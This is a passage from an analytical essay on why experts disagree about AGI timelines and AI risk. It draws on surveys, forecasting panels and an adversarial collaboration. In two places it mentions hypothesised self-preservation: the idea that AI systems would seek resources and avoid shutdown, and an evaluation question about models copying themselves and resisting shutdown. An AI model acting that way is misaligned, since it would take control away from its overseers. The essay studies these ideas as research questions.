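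The teams produced 1,253 estimates of immigration's effect on support for social programmes, ranging from strongly negative to strongly positive. Teams that favoured immigration tended to find that it increased support, while teams that opposed it tended to find the reverse. After adjusting for the researchers' disciplines and skills, Borjas and Breznau calculated that the difference between the two kinds of team was equivalent to moving from the 16th to the 63rd percentile of all the estimates.

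Five choices, such as whether to measure immigration by the number of foreign-born residents or by yearly arrivals, accounted for about two-thirds of this difference. Other researchers in the experiment reviewed the teams' methods without knowing the results. They rated teams at both political extremes lower than moderate teams.

This result would be unusually good evidence of motivated reasoning if it were secure, but only nine teams opposed immigration, and the researchers' politics were not randomly assigned. The teams had the same information, and the difference remained when Borjas and Breznau controlled for how strongly researchers already believed the claim they were testing. That control helps separate what researchers wanted to find from what they expected to find.

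The result may also depend on a few decisions by Borjas and Breznau themselves. In *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Finding* (2026), Auspurg and Brüderl argued that a coding error had effectively removed four teams whose results contradicted the hypothesis. The statistical model adjusted separately for each discipline category, and each of these teams was alone in its category, so the adjustment could match the team's result exactly and leave nothing for the team's politics to explain. When Auspurg and Brüderl changed the categories to include the four teams, the effect of politics was no longer statistically significant.

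Borjas and Breznau (2026), in *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl*, denied any coding error and saw no reason to correct their conclusions. They had reported that politics mattered in 88% of 883 models. According to Stats and Society's *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research*, their critics ran 84 models and found a significant effect only in the original one and two close variants. The two pairs of researchers used the same data but reached opposite conclusions by choosing different sets of models. Until someone settles which choices are right, the study is weak evidence that researchers' politics affect their results.

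Borjas and Breznau describe a simpler experiment, in which Abramowitz and colleagues asked psychologists to review a manuscript about students who had occupied a campus building. The manuscript had two versions, identical except that the activists had greater well-being than other students in the first and less in the second. Left-leaning psychologists rated the first version significantly higher. This shows that experts can judge the same methods differently because of the result. However, left-leaning reviewers may also have expected activists to be happier.

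AGI forecasters have more freedom than the immigration teams, who could not choose their data or their question. They can start from different historical comparisons, and no dataset will show which comparison is best. In Yang's experiment, giving AI agents less freedom in the analysis made their conclusions depend less on how the data was described. The greater freedom in AGI forecasting may let motives influence forecasts more, but it also gives people more ways to disagree honestly.

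### Who the experts work for

Forecasts of new technology can differ depending on where the forecaster works. *Quantifying the Effects of Expert Selection and Elicitation Design on Experts' Confidence* (Nemet, Diaz Anadon and Verdolini, 2017) combined 16 studies that had asked experts what five energy technologies, including solar power, nuclear power and carbon capture, would cost in 2030. The 169 experts gave a most likely cost, a best case with a 10% chance of a lower cost, and a worst case with a 10% chance of a higher one. Nemet and colleagues measured each expert's uncertainty by dividing the distance between the best and worst cases by the most likely cost.

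Academics and government experts were generally less certain than experts in private companies, though the size and direction of the difference varied by technology. Company experts may have been overconfident, perhaps because they wanted their industry to look predictable. They may also have known more about actual costs. Nemet and colleagues pointed out that people in industry probably work on different stages of a technology, attend different conferences and talk to different colleagues. People who are confident about a technology may also be more likely to take a job developing it. The comparison can't distinguish between these explanations.

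Experts also expressed 33% more uncertainty, on average, when researchers interviewed them in person than when they answered online or by post. For example, an expert whose most likely cost was 10 cents might give a range of 5 to 15 cents online and 4 to 17.3 cents in person. An interviewer can ask follow-up questions that prompt people to imagine more extreme outcomes. Surveys of AGI dates that use different methods could therefore show different levels of confidence even if the experts held the same beliefs.

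These results are most useful for technologies that already exist. An expert on solar power in 2010 could look up what a solar panel cost that year and how quickly its price had fallen. AGI has no such price or trend, so employers could have a larger effect on forecasts by influencing what people know and hope. But researchers at AI companies may have seen unreleased models, which would give them an advantage over outsiders.

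Exchange rate forecasts are a clearer comparison, because the main facts are public and few people choose an employer based on where they think a currency is heading. In a 1990 study of yen-dollar forecasts, Ito found that forecasters leaned towards outcomes that would benefit their employers, which he called "wishful expectations". A Japanese exporter, for example, gains from a weak yen because it makes its goods cheaper abroad. Laster and colleagues noted that Ito could not tell whether the bias was unconscious wishful thinking or strategic reporting.

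### Forecasting for publicity

Forecasters can also gain from standing out, whatever they predict. *Rational Bias in Macroeconomic Forecasts* (Laster, Bennett and Geoum, 1999) models forecasters who have the same information and agree on the probability of each outcome. Their employers reward them for accuracy and for the publicity that comes from being exactly right.

Suppose 100 economists all think growth next year has a 40% chance of being 2%, a 20% chance of being 1%, a 20% chance of being 3%, and a 10% chance each of being 0% and 4%. If employers care only about accuracy, all 100 will forecast 2%.

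Now suppose employers care only about publicity, and everyone who is exactly right shares it equally. If all 100 economists forecast 2%, each has a 40% chance of receiving 1% of the publicity, or 0.4% on average. An economist who switches to 4% has a 10% chance of receiving all of it, or 10% on average, which is 25 times as much. Economists will keep switching until 40 forecast 2%, 20 forecast 1%, 20 forecast 3%, 10 forecast 0% and 10 forecast 4%. Each then receives 1% of the publicity on average, and none would gain by switching.

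A newspaper reader would think the profession was deeply divided, even though all 100 economists believe the same thing. If employers also value accuracy, the forecasts will be less spread out.

Laster and colleagues tested the model on 20 years of growth forecasts in the newsletter *Blue Chip Economic Indicators*. Economists at banks and industrial companies, which use forecasts to plan their business, stayed closest to the average forecast. Independent forecasters, who gain most from publicity because they are selling their services, tended to stray furthest from it. The press had good reason to praise the winners and ignore the losers, since firms might otherwise stop taking part in its surveys. *Business Week*, for example, printed a profile and photograph of each year's most accurate forecaster.

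Lack of knowledge doesn't explain the independents' unusual forecasts well, because they could have copied the average forecast, which was public and more accurate than almost any individual's. But they may have trusted their own methods too much, and economists with unusual views may be more likely to leave a bank and work for themselves. *Forecaster (Mis-)Behavior* reports that individual forecasters revise their predictions too much, and that people who don't call themselves professional forecasters do the same. Publicity is unlikely to explain the habit in people who don't forecast for a living, which is another reason to be cautious about using it to explain the independents' forecasts.

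The incentive to stand out could affect AGI forecasts too, but the rewards for an extreme AGI forecast depend much less on whether it is accurate. An economist who predicts next year's growth gets publicity only after being proved right a year later. Someone who predicts AGI by 2028, or says that it will never happen, can attract attention immediately and may have moved to another subject before anyone can check. Since both very early and very late dates can attract attention, this incentive could widen the range of published dates without moving the average.

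## What surveys of AGI timelines show about who disagrees

People who answer a large anonymous survey gain no publicity by predicting an unusual date for AGI. Because people with different jobs and interests answer the same question, surveys can also show whether those who stand to gain from early AGI expect it sooner. So far, forecasts have differed much less between such groups than between different wordings of a question.

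### Current medians

The longest series of these surveys comes from AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* introduces its latest round, which surveyed people who had published at leading AI venues. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report, the researchers answered in December 2024 and AI Impacts published the results in September 2026. Together, the researchers gave a 50% chance that by 2042 machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people.

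A newer but much smaller poll used a looser definition. In October 2026, the news site Cybernews asked 103 AI researchers about a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 22.3% thought such a system already exists, 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% expected it in three to five years. These add up to 66%, so the middle respondent expected AGI by 2031 at the latest.

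| Who answered | When | What they forecast | Median | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel | April–May 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that AI beats the top tenth of professionals at nearly all non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost | 2050 | It happens before 2100 |
| Superforecasters on the same panel | April–May 2026 | The same | 2047 | The same |
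| AI Impacts' sample of 1,580 researchers | December 2024 | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2042 | Science continues without major disruption (2023 wording) |
| The same sample | December 2024 | Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply than people | 2098 | None reported |
| Cybernews's sample of 103 researchers | October 2026 | AI does a wide range of intellectual tasks as well as a well-trained person | By 2031 | None reported |

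The dates in the first two rows are partly forecasts of opinion, because the Forecasting Research Institute asked when more than half of its panel would agree that AGI exists. A panelist who expects AGI in 2040 but thinks colleagues will take five years to accept it should answer 2045. A footnote in the Institute's post also defines AGI differently, as AI that outperforms the best humans, not just the top tenth, on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. An AI could meet one definition years before it meets the other.

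The Cybernews answers are hard to reconcile. About 52% of the researchers thought that AGI requires a fundamental discovery. Since 66% thought that AGI exists or will arrive within five years, at least 18% must have believed both. Some of them may expect the discovery soon, but anyone who said that AGI already exists and that it still requires a breakthrough probably answered quickly.

Survey respondents also face no penalty for wrong answers. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), an academic AI researcher describes colleagues who say that AI will surely surpass people at every cognitive task soon enough, but who seem to live as before. They may be sincere and not know what to do differently. Even so, predicting an early date in a survey is weaker evidence of a firm belief than changing careers or making a large bet.

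### How wording moves the answers

AI Impacts varies its questions deliberately to measure how much wording matters. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, describe the 2023 round, which had 2,778 participants. They gave each person one of two formats for every question about dates:

- With fixed years, people estimated the probability that AI would reach a milestone within set periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years.
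- With fixed probabilities, people estimated how many years it would take for the probability to reach 10%, 50% and 90%.

Asking people by what year an event has a given probability should produce the same forecast as asking how probable it is by a given year, because both questions ask for points on the same curve. Someone who thinks there is a 50% chance within 17 years should give at least 50% when asked about 20 years. But when Grace and colleagues asked about machines that can do every task, people who were given probabilities reached 50% at 17 years, and people who were given years reached it at 34. The second group must therefore have thought, on average, that the chance within 20 years was below 50%.

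Motives cannot explain the difference between forecasts in the two question formats, because Grace and colleagues assigned the formats at random. Both groups should have contained similar proportions of company employees, worried parents and people who had staked their reputations on a date. The researchers don't know which format is more accurate, and gave both equal weight in their published dates.

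In the same survey, the gap between the forecasts for every task (2047) and every occupation (2116) was much larger, at 69 years. An occupation consists of tasks, so the second date should be no later than the first. In the December 2024 answers, the two dates were still 56 years apart.

Grace and colleagues could not explain the gap, though they noted several differences between the questions. Only the question about tasks included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption. People asked about occupations had first considered truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then named a job they thought would be among the last that machines could do. Thinking about particular jobs may have reminded them of obstacles to automation. Some may also have pictured physical work, or imagined employers actually replacing workers, although they had been instructed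 to consider only what was feasible.

The following gaps come from the AI Impacts surveys and the Forecasting Research Institute's panel:

| Comparison | Gap between median dates |
|---|---|
| Every occupation or every task, 2023 | 69 years |
| Every occupation or every task, 2024 | 56 years |
| Fixed years or fixed probabilities, 2023 | 17 years |
| Survey of 2022 or survey of 2023 | 13 years |
| First degree from Asia or from elsewhere, 2023 | 11 years |
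| Experts or superforecasters, 2026 | 3 years |

Question wording has the biggest effect even when forecasts are compared by waiting time, though the largest gaps in years look especially large because they involve distant dates. In 2023, respondents expected automation of every occupation in 93 years and of every task in 24, a ratio of almost four. Asking for the probability by a fixed year, rather than the year for a fixed probability, doubled the wait. In 2026, the experts' wait was only about 1.1 times the superforecasters'.

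The results also depend on how analysts combine the answers. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* reanalyses the 2023 data, combining the questions about tasks and occupations and taking the median of people's probabilities. This gives a 20% chance by 2048 and 50% by 2073. A motivated reader could choose to quote 2047, 2073 or 2116 without misreporting the survey.

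Researchers' forecasts for AI in general also seem only loosely connected to their forecasts for particular abilities. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the forecast date for machines that can do every task moved 13 years earlier, but the dates for 32 specific tasks moved only one year earlier on average, and 11 of them moved later. ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out between the surveys and may have changed researchers' general impression of AI more than their forecasts for specific tasks. However, the date for every task could also depend on a few very difficult ones, so the two kinds of forecast need not move together.

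### The expert panel

The Forecasting Research Institute questions a smaller group repeatedly and in more depth. When Murphy and colleagues reported the first results, its panel had 339 experts, including highly cited AI scientists, technical staff at leading AI companies, economists and people who work on AI policy. The Institute chose people governments would be likely to consult, so the panel is not a random sample of any profession.

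The experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey and wrote explanations averaging 92 words. For many questions they also gave 25th and 75th percentiles, which show how unsure they were. The same people answer for three years, so changes in the panel's median are less likely to come from changes in who takes part. Of the 264 experts and superforecasters who estimated AI's impact by 2040 in both the 2025 and 2026 surveys, most hardly changed their answers, but on average both groups expected a somewhat larger impact in 2026 than they had in 2025.

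Murphy and colleagues' careful survey design still produced a misleading result. They described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize and does years of research in days or weeks. Their original report stated that the average expert gave this scenario a 23% chance and the slow one a 28% chance.

But the experts had been asked to estimate what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario, at the end of 2030, as the best match for the world. That percentage can differ greatly from the probability that the scenario will happen. Suppose one expert is certain that 23% of the panel will choose rapid progress, while another thinks there is a 23% chance that everyone will choose it and a 77% chance that nobody will. Both should answer 23%, although the first is sure that most of the panel will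 choose a different scenario.

After the blogger titotal and other readers pointed out the mistake, the Forecasting Research Institute corrected its report and *Introducing LEAP*, its online announcement of the panel. The corrected version says that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose rapid progress.

Discussion of titotal's post *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* also raised a problem with the survey's scenarios. The slow scenario seemed to include a household robot that users of the forecasting website Metaculus did not expect until mid-2032. Someone who doubted that such a robot would exist by 2030 had no slower scenario to choose. Murphy and colleagues summarised slow progress as a plateau close to current abilities, but one critic thought it described something close to AGI. A panelist wrote that even the moderate scenario seemed achievable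 with existing systems. Their disagreement was therefore partly about what the scenarios meant, as well as about the future.

### Do people with a stake give different dates?

Murphy and colleagues found only small differences between the forecasts of computer scientists, economists, industry professionals and policy professionals, and few of these were statistically significant. Most of the disagreement was therefore between people in the same line of work. If money strongly biased forecasts, there might have been a larger difference, with people in the AI industry predicting faster progress than academics and policy researchers.

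This is evidence against a large effect of employment but not against a modest one, because dividing 339 people into four groups leaves too few in each to detect small differences. These results come from the panel's first three surveys, which covered many AI questions, while the 2050 date came from the eighth. Staff who agree to spend most of an hour on a survey may also differ from their colleagues.

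Company leaders give much earlier dates. According to Murphy and colleagues, leaders of top AI companies predicted human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029, and most of the panel disagreed. Leaders have more money at stake than their staff, but they also speak publicly to investors, governments and potential recruits. Their forecasts could differ because of motivated reasoning, strategic reporting, information that others lack, or the kind of person who chooses to run an AI company.

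Comparing experts with superforecasters gives another small piece of evidence. Superforecasters mostly work outside AI, so they have less reason to want AGI to seem close. In the first surveys they expected slightly less progress than the experts, which fits a theory based on self-interest. By spring 2026, the superforecasters' median date for AGI was three years earlier than the experts'. The superforecasters also expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2028, compared with 2030 for the experts and 2037 for the public. The experts' jobs hadn't changed much in nine months, so the reversal more likely came from how each group responded to new evidence.

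The pattern for hopes about AI is closer to wishful thinking. In a Forecasting Research Institute survey, about 70% of superforecasters, 58% of experts and 42% of the public expected AI's overall impact on the United States over 20 years to be positive. Superforecasters also gave the earliest date for eight-hour tasks, and the public gave the latest. But people may expect larger benefits because they think AI will become capable sooner. As with nanotechnology, people who are relaxed about new technology may also learn more about it. Three group averages are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

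The 2023 AI Impacts survey found a clearer difference between regions. Researchers who did their first degree in Asia gave a date 11 years earlier than other researchers did for when machines will be able to do every task. Personal benefit seems unlikely to explain this, since researchers from both groups work for the same companies and publish at the same conferences. Attitudes to technology may differ between countries, or people may read phrases such as "every task" slightly differently. Grace and colleagues did not establish the cause.

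The answers to one question in that survey do look self-serving. When the researchers named one of the last jobs that machines would be able to do, they most often chose work in computing and mathematics (91 answers), ahead of the sciences (77). AI researchers may like to think their own work is unusually hard to automate. But they also know its difficulties better than those of nursing or plumbing, and they had just answered a question about automating AI research, which would have brought such jobs to mind.

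Academics may also have professional reasons to avoid bold forecasts. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* describes the "AI winters", periods when the field had a bad reputation because researchers had promised too much. Academics responded by emphasising rigorous results and avoiding predictions. A researcher trained in that tradition might give a late date, or no date, without wanting AGI to be far off. But the habit that protected the field from exaggeration in the 1990s might now make forecasts too cautious.

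### Safety researchers and people who work on AGI

People who dread AGI can have motives to predict either an early or a late arrival. An early forecast from a safety researcher is therefore evidence against simple wishful thinking, but other motives could still have influenced it.

In a 2025 survey of 111 AI experts, Severin Field examined whether they disagreed about risk partly because they knew different things. Only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all have reason to seek resources and avoid being shut down. The experts least concerned about catastrophic risk were also the least familiar with such ideas. They may be unconcerned because they haven't encountered the arguments, or they may not have read about a danger they already thought unlikely. Field measured views about risk, so his results do not show that knowing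 these ideas leads people to expect AGI sooner.

People who work specifically on AGI seem to expect human-level AI sooner than other AI researchers do. AI Impacts found this difference in an older comparison of surveys and public statements. People who already expected AGI soon may have been more likely to choose to work on it, which could explain the difference even if the work didn't affect anyone's beliefs. The data predate today's language models, so they are a poor guide to how large the difference is now.

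### AGI within one's own lifetime

Some people suspect that forecasters predict AGI just in time to benefit from it themselves. This idea is called the Maes–Garreau law, after the computer scientist Pattie Maes and the writer Joel Garreau. Someone who hopes that advanced AI will cure ageing has a reason to predict that it will arrive before their own death.

In 2012, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala used the collection of 95 older predictions that Sarma and colleagues cite to test whether forecasters tend to predict that human-level AI will arrive shortly before their own likely deaths. Where they knew a forecaster's age, they compared the years until the predicted arrival with the forecaster's remaining life expectancy. They found no cluster of predictions shortly before the forecasters' likely deaths. Their test does not rule out a weaker effect, in which people who hope to see AGI shift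 their dates earlier by varying amounts.

Researchers who collected published predictions of human-level AI found that people often placed it 15 to 25 years ahead, whenever they were writing. A date about 20 years away is close enough to interest an audience but far enough away that the forecaster may have retired before anyone can check it. But the data were weak, because people had chosen to publish their predictions, in everything from academic papers to popular books, and the researchers had to convert many vague statements into specific years. People who expected AI in 100 years may have been less likely to write about it.

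The AI Impacts surveys offer a better check, because each one asked a large group a similar question. Between 2016 and 2024, the median date moved from 2061 to 2042, and the wait shrank from 45 years to 18. If AGI always seemed about 20 years away, the median date should have moved eight years later. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave medians of 2047 and 2050, which were 21 and 24 years away and within the suspicious range, but the institute has asked for them only once. If the panel gives 2060 in 2036, the old pattern will look more convincing.

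### Two camps or one broad spread

Survey answers about AGI are more evenly spread than public arguments, which often feature one person who expects it in a few years and another who thinks it is a fantasy. Murphy and colleagues asked experts for the probability that, by 2040, AI will solve or substantially help to solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous mathematical problems. The median answer was 60%, and half of the experts answered between 30% and 81%, with a quarter below that range and a quarter above it. The Cybernews answers were also spread out, from researchers who thought AGI already exists to the 3.9% who thought it impossible.

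About half of the variation in the panel's forecasts comes from each expert's own uncertainty. If every expert agreed on the same central forecast but stayed as unsure as before, the combined range would narrow by only about 30%. (This treats variation as variance, the square of the typical spread. Individual uncertainty accounts for 0.49 of the variance, so the spread would shrink to the square root of 0.49, or 0.7, of its original size.) Removing all bias would therefore still leave a wide range of possible dates.

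Researchers who disagree about dates may still expect AI to develop in much the same order. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews in which participants described AI first helping with programming, then handling parts of research under human direction, and finally carrying out whole research projects alone. The participants differed widely on when this would happen and how quickly. People who expect the same steps at different speeds disagree about less than people who expect different futures, and they should be able to say in advance which results would change their minds.

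Field did find two camps among his experts, one that saw AI mainly as a tool people can control and another that saw it as an agent that could escape control. They also differed on how important AI safety is. A person can expect a controllable AGI in 2030 or an uncontrollable one in 2070, but someone who hears the two groups argue about risk could easily assume that they also form two camps on timelines.

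AI researchers don't seem to think they are deeply divided. In the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues asked 671 people how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about when machines would be able to do every task. 10% said "a lot", 46% said "a moderate amount" and 44% said "not much". Their forecasts covered a wide range, so some of those who reported little disagreement were probably wrong. They may also have had only a vague idea of what other researchers thought, or may not have considered a gap of 15 years large when the question was so uncertain.

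### Why group differences don't reveal motives

Even a large and reliable difference between groups would not show that motives caused it, partly because only some people in each group reply to surveys. AI Impacts sent its latest survey to 19,874 email addresses and received replies from about 10%. Suppose half of all researchers expect AGI by 2040, and 12% of that half reply, compared with 8% of the other half. The overall response rate is still 10%, but 60% of the replies come from people who expect AGI by 2040.

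For the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues found similar response rates across most groups they could compare. This eases concern about bias from characteristics that researchers can look up for nonrespondents, such as where they work, but researchers can't look up when nonrespondents expect AGI. Portfolio also reports that the 2024 survey probably included too few people from leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less at the conferences AI Impacts sampled from. If their staff expect AGI early, the survey's median may be too late.

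Groups can also disagree because people choose which one to join. Suppose 2,000 graduates are evenly divided over whether AGI will arrive by 2035. If 200 of those who expect it and 50 of those who doubt it join AI companies, and nobody changes their mind, 80% of the new staff will expect AGI by 2035, compared with 46% of the other graduates.

Suppose instead that 125 people from each side join, and 75 of the doubters change their minds at work. Again, 80% of the new staff expect AGI by 2035, compared with 50% of the other graduates. It would be hard to tell these two cases apart from a survey taken afterwards. The survey also wouldn't show why the 75 changed their minds. They might have wanted their shares to become valuable, or seen an impressive unreleased model.

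Researchers could learn more by surveying the same people before and after they change jobs. If graduates who join AI companies already forecast early dates, selection explains much of the difference. If their forecasts change only after they join, selection explains less, and new information and new motives are both possible causes. People who leave the industry would be especially informative, because they keep what they learned but lose the salary. If their forecasts suddenly moved later soon after they sold their shares, that would suggest money had influenced them, unless they left because they had lost confidence in AGI.

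The Forecasting Research Institute's panel could provide some of this evidence, since it follows the same people for three years, but only if enough panelists change employers and the institute asks them the same AGI question each time. The institute could also randomly vary the question's wording to check that a person's new date reflects a change of mind and not a different reading of "AGI".

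## Attempts to close the gap through debate and adversarial collaboration

People answer surveys alone, so surveys can't show whether they would still disagree after hearing each other's arguments. The Forecasting Research Institute has twice brought opposing forecasters together to argue at length, first in a large tournament and then in a much smaller group. Both projects concerned the risk that AI will destroy humanity, but the researchers also asked about dates in the smaller one.

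### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

From June to October 2022, 169 superforecasters and experts took part in the four-stage Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, forecasting threats to humanity such as nuclear war, engineered diseases and AI. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, rewarded participants for persuading others as well as for accuracy.

The AI experts and superforecasters did not persuade each other much. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) reports that the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, compared with 0.38% for the median superforecaster. Yet the two groups often agreed about the near future. For example, the experts expected an AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030 and the superforecasters in 2035, and both dates proved too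 late.

Some readers blamed the tournament. Scott Alexander suspected that many participants were new to the arguments about AI extinction and couldn't absorb them in a couple of months while also working on a dozen other questions. Peter McCluskey, who took part, noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning. He also admitted that he had been a poor advocate. He had spent so long on LessWrong that he had mostly forgotten that intelligent people thought recent AI progress was hype, and he was unprepared to explain why he disagreed.

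### Eight weeks of argument

In April and May 2023, Rosenberg and colleagues tried again with an adversarial collaboration, a joint study in which people who disagree try to settle beforehand what evidence would change their minds. They recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had put the chance of human extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament and had explained their reasons well. They also recruited 11 "concerned" participants, mostly AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the field, whom they expected to put the risk above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, recommended many of the concerned participants.

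Every participant estimated the chance that AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100. The term meant either human extinction or a collapse that kept the population below one million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for a million years.

The participants argued on a private forum, and every two weeks each had a video call with someone from the other side, where they had to summarise each other's views. Moderators stepped in when exchanges became combative. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, compared with 31 for the median concerned participant. The sceptics also had extra reading on AI risk and could question specialists from DeepMind and elsewhere, so they probably saw more of the other side's arguments than the concerned group did.

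After eight weeks, the sceptics' median estimate had risen from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's had fallen from 25% to 20%. Converted to odds, the concerned group's median was 333 times the sceptics' at the start and 208 times at the end. A sceptic at 0.12% would need about five independent results, each with a likelihood ratio of 3, to reach 20%.

Even these changes had little to do with the debate. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them, but three of the six said this was because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously, which happened outside the project. A fourth had re-examined how often humans drove related species to extinction and found the record less bleak than expected. Apart from one sceptic who corrected a typing error, five sceptics raised their estimates and four lowered them.

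One sceptic started at one in 100 million, then estimated a roughly 50% chance of changing this figure within seven years, and realised that any change would almost certainly be upwards. An estimate expected to rise is already too low, by the martingale property described earlier, so they multiplied theirs by ten. They later multiplied it by ten again, with "very little in the way of logic". Forecasts this small are evidently imprecise, and whether someone gives one in a million or one in 100 million may be weak evidence of what they believe.

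### Whether each side understood the other

Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations for the remaining gap: the groups had not understood each other, expected different events by 2030, expected different things in the longer run, or disagreed about matters much broader than AI.

To check whether the two groups understood each other, the researchers asked participants for the three best arguments on each side. The groups' answers mostly matched. Both gave the same arguments for the sceptics' side: many things would have to go wrong for humanity to die out, killing everyone is hard, and the case for danger is mostly theoretical. Sceptics said the concerned group thought AI systems would be hard to align (to give the goals their makers intend) and that competition would make AI companies careless.

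The concerned group's summaries of the sceptics' case matched the sceptics' own arguments less closely on timelines. Several sceptics argued that 2100 is too soon to expect AI capable of exterminating people. The concerned group gave this argument less attention, although two of them mentioned how long it would take to build AI into the economy.

Summarising an argument is also easier than passing Caplan's ideological Turing test, which requires participants to pass as an opponent. Some participants complained that the other side had misunderstood them, and three of the 11 concerned participants were dissatisfied with the sceptics. Rosenberg and colleagues call their evidence against misunderstanding "moderate" in the summary and "strong" in the conclusion. "Moderate" seems more accurate, but simple ignorance of the other side's case no longer plausibly explains a gap this large.

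### What a crux is worth

If the groups disagreed because they expected different events by 2030, seeing what happens should eventually bring them together. Rosenberg and colleagues therefore looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would change someone's view. They and the participants thought of about 250. Participants spent about ten minutes on each of the 33 most promising and about an hour on each of four questions. For each question, they estimated how likely an event was and how likely an existential catastrophe would be if it happened.

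The researchers then calculated each crux's value of information, which measures how much a person can expect to learn about the main question from the answer. It is based on the logarithmic score, a way of grading forecasts by the logarithm of the probability they gave to what actually happened. If an answer moves someone from probability p to probability q, and q is right, their expected improvement in score is:

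gain = q × log(q / p) + (1 − q) × log((1 − q) / (1 − p))

The value of information is the average of this gain over the possible answers, weighted by how likely the person thinks each one is. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate it with someone who gives catastrophe a 25% chance and finds a crux with a 20% chance of happening. Using logarithms to base 10, the gains are:

| Answer | Chance of this answer | New probability of catastrophe | Gain |
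|---|---|---|---|
| The event happens | 20% | 6.2% | 0.0536 |
| It does not happen | 80% | 29.7% | 0.0025 |

The average gain is 0.2 × 0.0536 + 0.8 × 0.0025, or about 0.0127. Learning for certain whether AI would cause a catastrophe would be worth 0.244 to the same person, so this crux is worth about 5% as much.

The figure is low partly because the crux has only a one-in-five chance of cutting this person's estimate by three-quarters, and would otherwise raise it by less than five percentage points. The figure also depends on the measure. If value is measured by the average change in the estimate, the crux is worth a fifth of the oracle, because it would move this person by 7.5 percentage points and the oracle would move them by 37.5.

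For at least half of the concerned participants, their own best question was worth at least 5.3% of the oracle, and for at least half of the sceptics, at least 9.5%. Popular topics were worth much less. For example, whether AI would help American economic growth average 4% a year until 2030 made no difference to the median person in either group.

These numbers can't reveal motivated reasoning of the kind modelled earlier. Participants did not state how they would respond if an event failed to happen. The researchers calculated these responses by assuming the martingale property, so every participant satisfies it automatically.

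### Why the best crux closes so little of the gap

A question can teach both sides a great deal and leave them as far apart as before. Rosenberg and colleagues therefore also calculated the value of discrimination, which is how much two people's disagreement should shrink, on average, once they know the answer. They measured disagreement by adding what each person would gain in logarithmic score by adopting the other's estimate if the other was right. For two probabilities a and b, this works out as:

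disagreement = (a − b) × (log odds of a − log odds of b)

The best crux for bringing the groups together was whether METR, or a similar organisation, would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models can find ways to copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Of the 121 possible pairs of a sceptic and a concerned participant, 49 would converge most on this question. The report's figures for a typical pair, a sceptic called Blake and a concerned participant called Yael, are:

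| | Blake's estimate | Yael's estimate | Gap in percentage points | Disagreement on the logarithmic measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 | 0.493 |
| If evaluators find these abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 | 0.696 |
| If they don't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 | 0.401 |

Blake gave a 15% chance that evaluators would find these abilities, and Yael gave 31.5%. Rosenberg and colleagues took the geometric mean of their odds, which gives 22.2%. Weighting the last two rows accordingly gives an average disagreement of 0.466, about 5.35% lower than their current disagreement. Reducing the original gap of 22.7 points by 5.35% gives the 21.48 points that Rosenberg and colleagues report. Averaging the percentage-point gaps directly gives about 21.7 points.

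A dramatic discovery about AI would therefore push Blake and Yael further apart in percentage points. Yael would become much more worried, while Blake would treat it as very weak evidence, with a likelihood ratio of about 1.1. The expected convergence comes from the more likely case, in which evaluators find nothing by 2030 and Yael becomes a little less worried.

The martingale property also limits how much any crux could narrow the gap between Blake and Yael. If they gave the event the same probability, the gap in percentage points could not shrink on average. It can shrink only because Yael thinks the event is more likely than Blake does, and the difference between 15% and 31.5% is fairly small. An event is a good crux only if people disagree strongly about whether it will happen but agree on what it would mean. Forecasters with very different views of AGI may not have such a crux, particularly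 if, like the tournament's participants, they expect similar progress over the next few years.

The answers were also unstable. When concerned participants spent ten minutes considering two AI incidents that killed large and growing numbers of people, their median estimate of catastrophe given such incidents was 37%, above their starting estimate. After they spent about an hour on a similar question, it was 17%, below their starting estimate. Concerned participants also often predicted that new AI policies would hardly affect their estimates, yet three of them lowered theirs during the project because of how policymakers and the public were responding.

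Most of the cruxes will resolve by 2030. Researchers could then compare how participants said they would respond with how they do respond, much as Tetlock did with his experts' reputational bets. If a sceptic had said that a certain discovery would make them ten times more worried, and then found reasons not to be, that would be better evidence of motivated reasoning than anything in the original eight weeks.

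### Agreement on powerful AI, disagreement on what follows

The groups agreed that something close to AGI would probably be developed by 2100. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance, and the median concerned participant 88%, that someone would develop "powerful AI" by then, meaning AI that exceeds human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains.

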